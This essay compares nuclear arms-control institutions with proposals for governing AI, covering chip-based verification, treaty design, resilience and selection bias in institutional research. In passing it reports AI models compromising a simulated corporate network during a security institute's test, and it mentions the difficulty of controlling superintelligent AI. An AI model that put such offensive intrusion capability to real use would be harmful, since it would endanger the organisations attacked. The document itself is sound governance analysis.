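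Many of the 43 works argue against copying a nuclear institution outright. Some adapt nuclear concepts instead, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues do with deterrence. In their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the threat of rivals attacking its data centres deters a state from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and concludes that an AI developer shouldn't put off safety research in the hope that a secret lead will leave time for it later. A third group cites the 1946 plan as evidence that governments can take radical proposals seriously.

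Hatz also reports the usual cautions that nobody can rerun history and that one case proves little. The part of nuclear history most relevant to AI also keeps changing. Early works in the review focused on the 1940s, while recent ones more often discuss the IAEA, arms-control treaties and reactor safety. AI may change faster than researchers can publish comparisons.

Hatz argues that differences between the technologies can make the analogy more useful, since it is worth learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That is true, but it makes the analogy's value hard to disprove, because similarities and differences both count in its favour. The selection rules also favour the analogy, because a researcher who decided that nuclear history was irrelevant and wrote about aviation instead would not be among the 43.

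### Lessons from five security agreements

Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. Their main lesson is that agreements need strong verification, which the IAEA and OPCW had and the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because germs are harder to count than plutonium or artillery shells. That difficulty made inspections hard to agree on and would also have made them less effective. Having inspectors won't be enough for an AI treaty, which also needs verification methods that suit AI.

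They also find that every way of sharing power has a drawback. Bodies that decide by consensus become deadlocked, as the Wassenaar Arrangement did. A treaty between two countries avoids this but can break down when relations worsen, as New START did after Russia invaded Ukraine. For AI, they suggest either a deal between the United States and China or a broader agreement that gives leading AI powers permanent seats or extra votes.

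Their remaining lessons are that states will probably tolerate intrusive inspection of AI only in proportion to the danger they perceive, and that an agency needs experts who can keep up with the technology. Wasil and colleagues suggest attracting these experts by giving the agency constructive work as well as policing, as the consultants of 1946 hoped to do.

### Why nuclear controls might transfer

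Even critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons accept that AI depends on physical hardware. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare the chips behind a large model to the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, and say that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) acknowledges that a few companies dominate the design and production of advanced chips.

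Haydn Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses, builds on this concentration. It would be a kind of Non-Proliferation Treaty for the best AI chips. Hatz cites an analysis by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. There are also only a handful of leading developers to watch.

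The other argument for applying dual-use governance to AI is the size of the possible harm. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, objected that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown what a bomb could do. The objection was reasonable in June 2023, but AI agents have since broken into outside organisations' systems. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. Serious harm from AI is no longer hypothetical, although none of this shows that AI could kill everyone.

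The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks people exaggerate how clear things were after Hiroshima. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain then as AI's does now, and that several leading figures doubted they could stop the bomb from spreading. An institution doesn't necessarily have to wait until everyone agrees about the danger.

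### What the differences would change

Nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can find, as Afina and Lewis point out, but someone who copies a model may leave none that an outsider can see. Inspectors would therefore have to check a model while the developer is still training it, and a short training run could begin and end between monthly inspections, which are frequent enough for plutonium.

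In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a system that detects a banned model only after someone has copied it provides "information, not a warning". Daley wants continuous checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that governments have agreed in advance.

The line between civil and military AI is also hard to draw. Klyman and Piliero think the line is much sharper for nuclear technology. Röhrlich replies that governments had to negotiate that line, and that most proliferation crises were arguments about where it lay.

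Such lines can become clearer as a technology develops. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted on-site inspections because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, and the two governments could agree on limits and check them by satellite. An AI institution would need the authority to redraw its line as models and tests change.

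If no workable line exists, governments can restrict behaviour instead. Klyman and Piliero cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limits how close to one another warships of any type may operate and requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. An AI version could require notice of large training runs and dangerous incidents. Rules like these can still apply when technology changes, but they are easy to break. Klyman and Piliero also praise a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

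Another difference is private ownership. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Each member of a treaty would therefore need its own regulator. Klyman and Piliero would borrow from the Outer Space Treaty, under which a country is responsible for what its companies do in space. They would also require companies to assess an advanced model's risks in a secure facility before release. Private ownership has one advantage for regulators, since courts can fine companies or order them to hand over records, and no court had that power over the Soviet Union.

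AI also changes much faster than governments negotiate. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, says AI governance has to work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow. One remedy is to let a technical body change the details so that governments don't have to renegotiate the whole agreement. Afina and Lewis mention the International Telecommunication Union, whose members revise the rules for radio at regular conferences.

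An agreement could also have an expiry date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies what achievement would end it, while most of their exit terms cover how an unhappy member can leave. The paper recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far.

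Governments could start work on verification before they agree on anything else. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Their methods later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Rounds of testing for AI would need to be much shorter, but they could begin now.

Finally, AI is useful almost everywhere. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calls this the biggest obstacle, because a country can't restrict military AI without also restricting AI that makes its economy more productive. AI Frontiers adds that the military value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Governments will therefore find it harder to agree on where to set a limit. These difficulties favour controlling only the few most capable systems and offering members something in return.

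Wide use also makes inspections reveal more, so governments have to decide how much inspection to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley explains that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

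Daley expects a similar problem with AI to reinforce itself. Governments that fear spying will restrict access, which will leave others in doubt and lead them to demand more access. The proposed remedy is monitoring that shows whether a country has kept the agreement and reveals as little else as possible. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

The institutions the critics prefer aren't necessarily weaker than the nuclear ones. Afina and Lewis, like AI Frontiers, recommend learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, which can forbid a company to sell a drug, whereas the IAEA can't forbid anyone to run a reactor. AI Frontiers also recommends the Law of the Sea convention as a model, though the seabed regulator that the convention created has spent more than 25 years on a mining code. The dispute is partly about which technology AI resembles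 and partly about whether to begin with national regulators or an international agency, and answering one question doesn't settle the other.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that controlling who has AI should not be the main focus of policy. They criticise non-proliferation, which they define as any policy that limits how many people have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on publishing model weights.

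They argue that enforcing non-proliferation would have to become increasingly intrusive, because too many people already know how to build capable models and training keeps getting cheaper. Non-proliferation also fails as a defence if one model leaks, and it concentrates power in a few companies. If thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw affects them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

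Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from attacks and recover from them. Governments could protect whistleblowers, screen orders for synthetic DNA, help hospitals and schools test their defences, and pay people to report software flaws. Most of these measures would help however AI develops. In a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that resilience also suits slower and more diffuse harms.

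*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal procedures. The letter that forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 did all three. The paper suggests that governments may like such measures partly because an executive can act alone, while resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

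AI developments in 2026 support parts of their argument. In December the researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones, so restricting closed models wouldn't delay access to similar capabilities for long. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents also suggests that restrictions can hinder defenders.

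Other evidence from 2026 is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI that finds software flaws to help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automated tools did. Defenders benefit only after they have fixed a flaw, and people fix flaws slowly. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Attacks are also cheap now. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, breaking into the network with the newer OpenAI model typically cost $168.

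The two approaches work better together than the essays' contrast suggests. Software makers usually get about three months to fix a reported flaw, so restricting a new model for that long could give defenders time to use it first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early government testing, done well, could have this benefit. But three months is far too short to replace an encryption algorithm.

Resilience is also less convincing for harm that nobody can recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They also want governments to promote competition, including through open models. They admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and suggest proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a published model, so publishing the most capable ones does not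 meet their own standard for choosing policies.

### The institutions that nobody built

Most of the comparisons behind these arguments are flawed because researchers mainly study agreements that exist. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complain in *International Nonregimes* that research on international institutions has "no control groups". For instance, governments had made no treaty on deforestation or short-range nuclear weapons, but few scholars had asked why.

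Suppose governments face 40 shared problems, scientists campaign for a treaty on every one, and governments sign ten treaties. A researcher who studies only those ten will find a campaign behind each and may conclude that campaigning was decisive, even though scientists also campaigned on the 30 problems that produced no treaty. Dimitrov and colleagues give a real example. Networks of experts are supposed to be crucial to environmental treaties, but they were also active on coral reefs, for which no treaty exists.

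All five agreements that Wasil and colleagues discuss came into force. But Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arms control "exceedingly rare historically". They attribute this to the difficulty of making a country's weapons visible enough to prove compliance without making the country vulnerable. A list of treaties that came into force therefore makes an AI agreement look easier to reach than it probably is.

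Failed talks about technologies with many uses may be more informative. Starting in 1978, American and Soviet negotiators tried several times to limit anti-satellite weapons. They couldn't agree, partly because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one, and neither side wanted inspectors looking closely at its own spacecraft. AI poses the same problems, since a model with peaceful uses can also be used to do harm, and countries don't want inspectors looking closely at their systems.

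The historical record can make agreements look less or more effective than they were. An agreement that prevents an arms race may get too little credit because nobody can observe the race that didn't happen. Undetected cheating has the opposite effect, since a country with a secret programme like the Soviet biological weapons one, but no defectors to reveal it, might still be counted as compliant.

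These biases mostly affect claims about politics, such as how often rivals agree or which kind of institution lasts. They have less effect on findings about how a control works. The amount of plutonium that a 1% measurement error can hide doesn't depend on how many treaties governments have failed to sign, and neither does the chance that a random check of chips will find a missing one.
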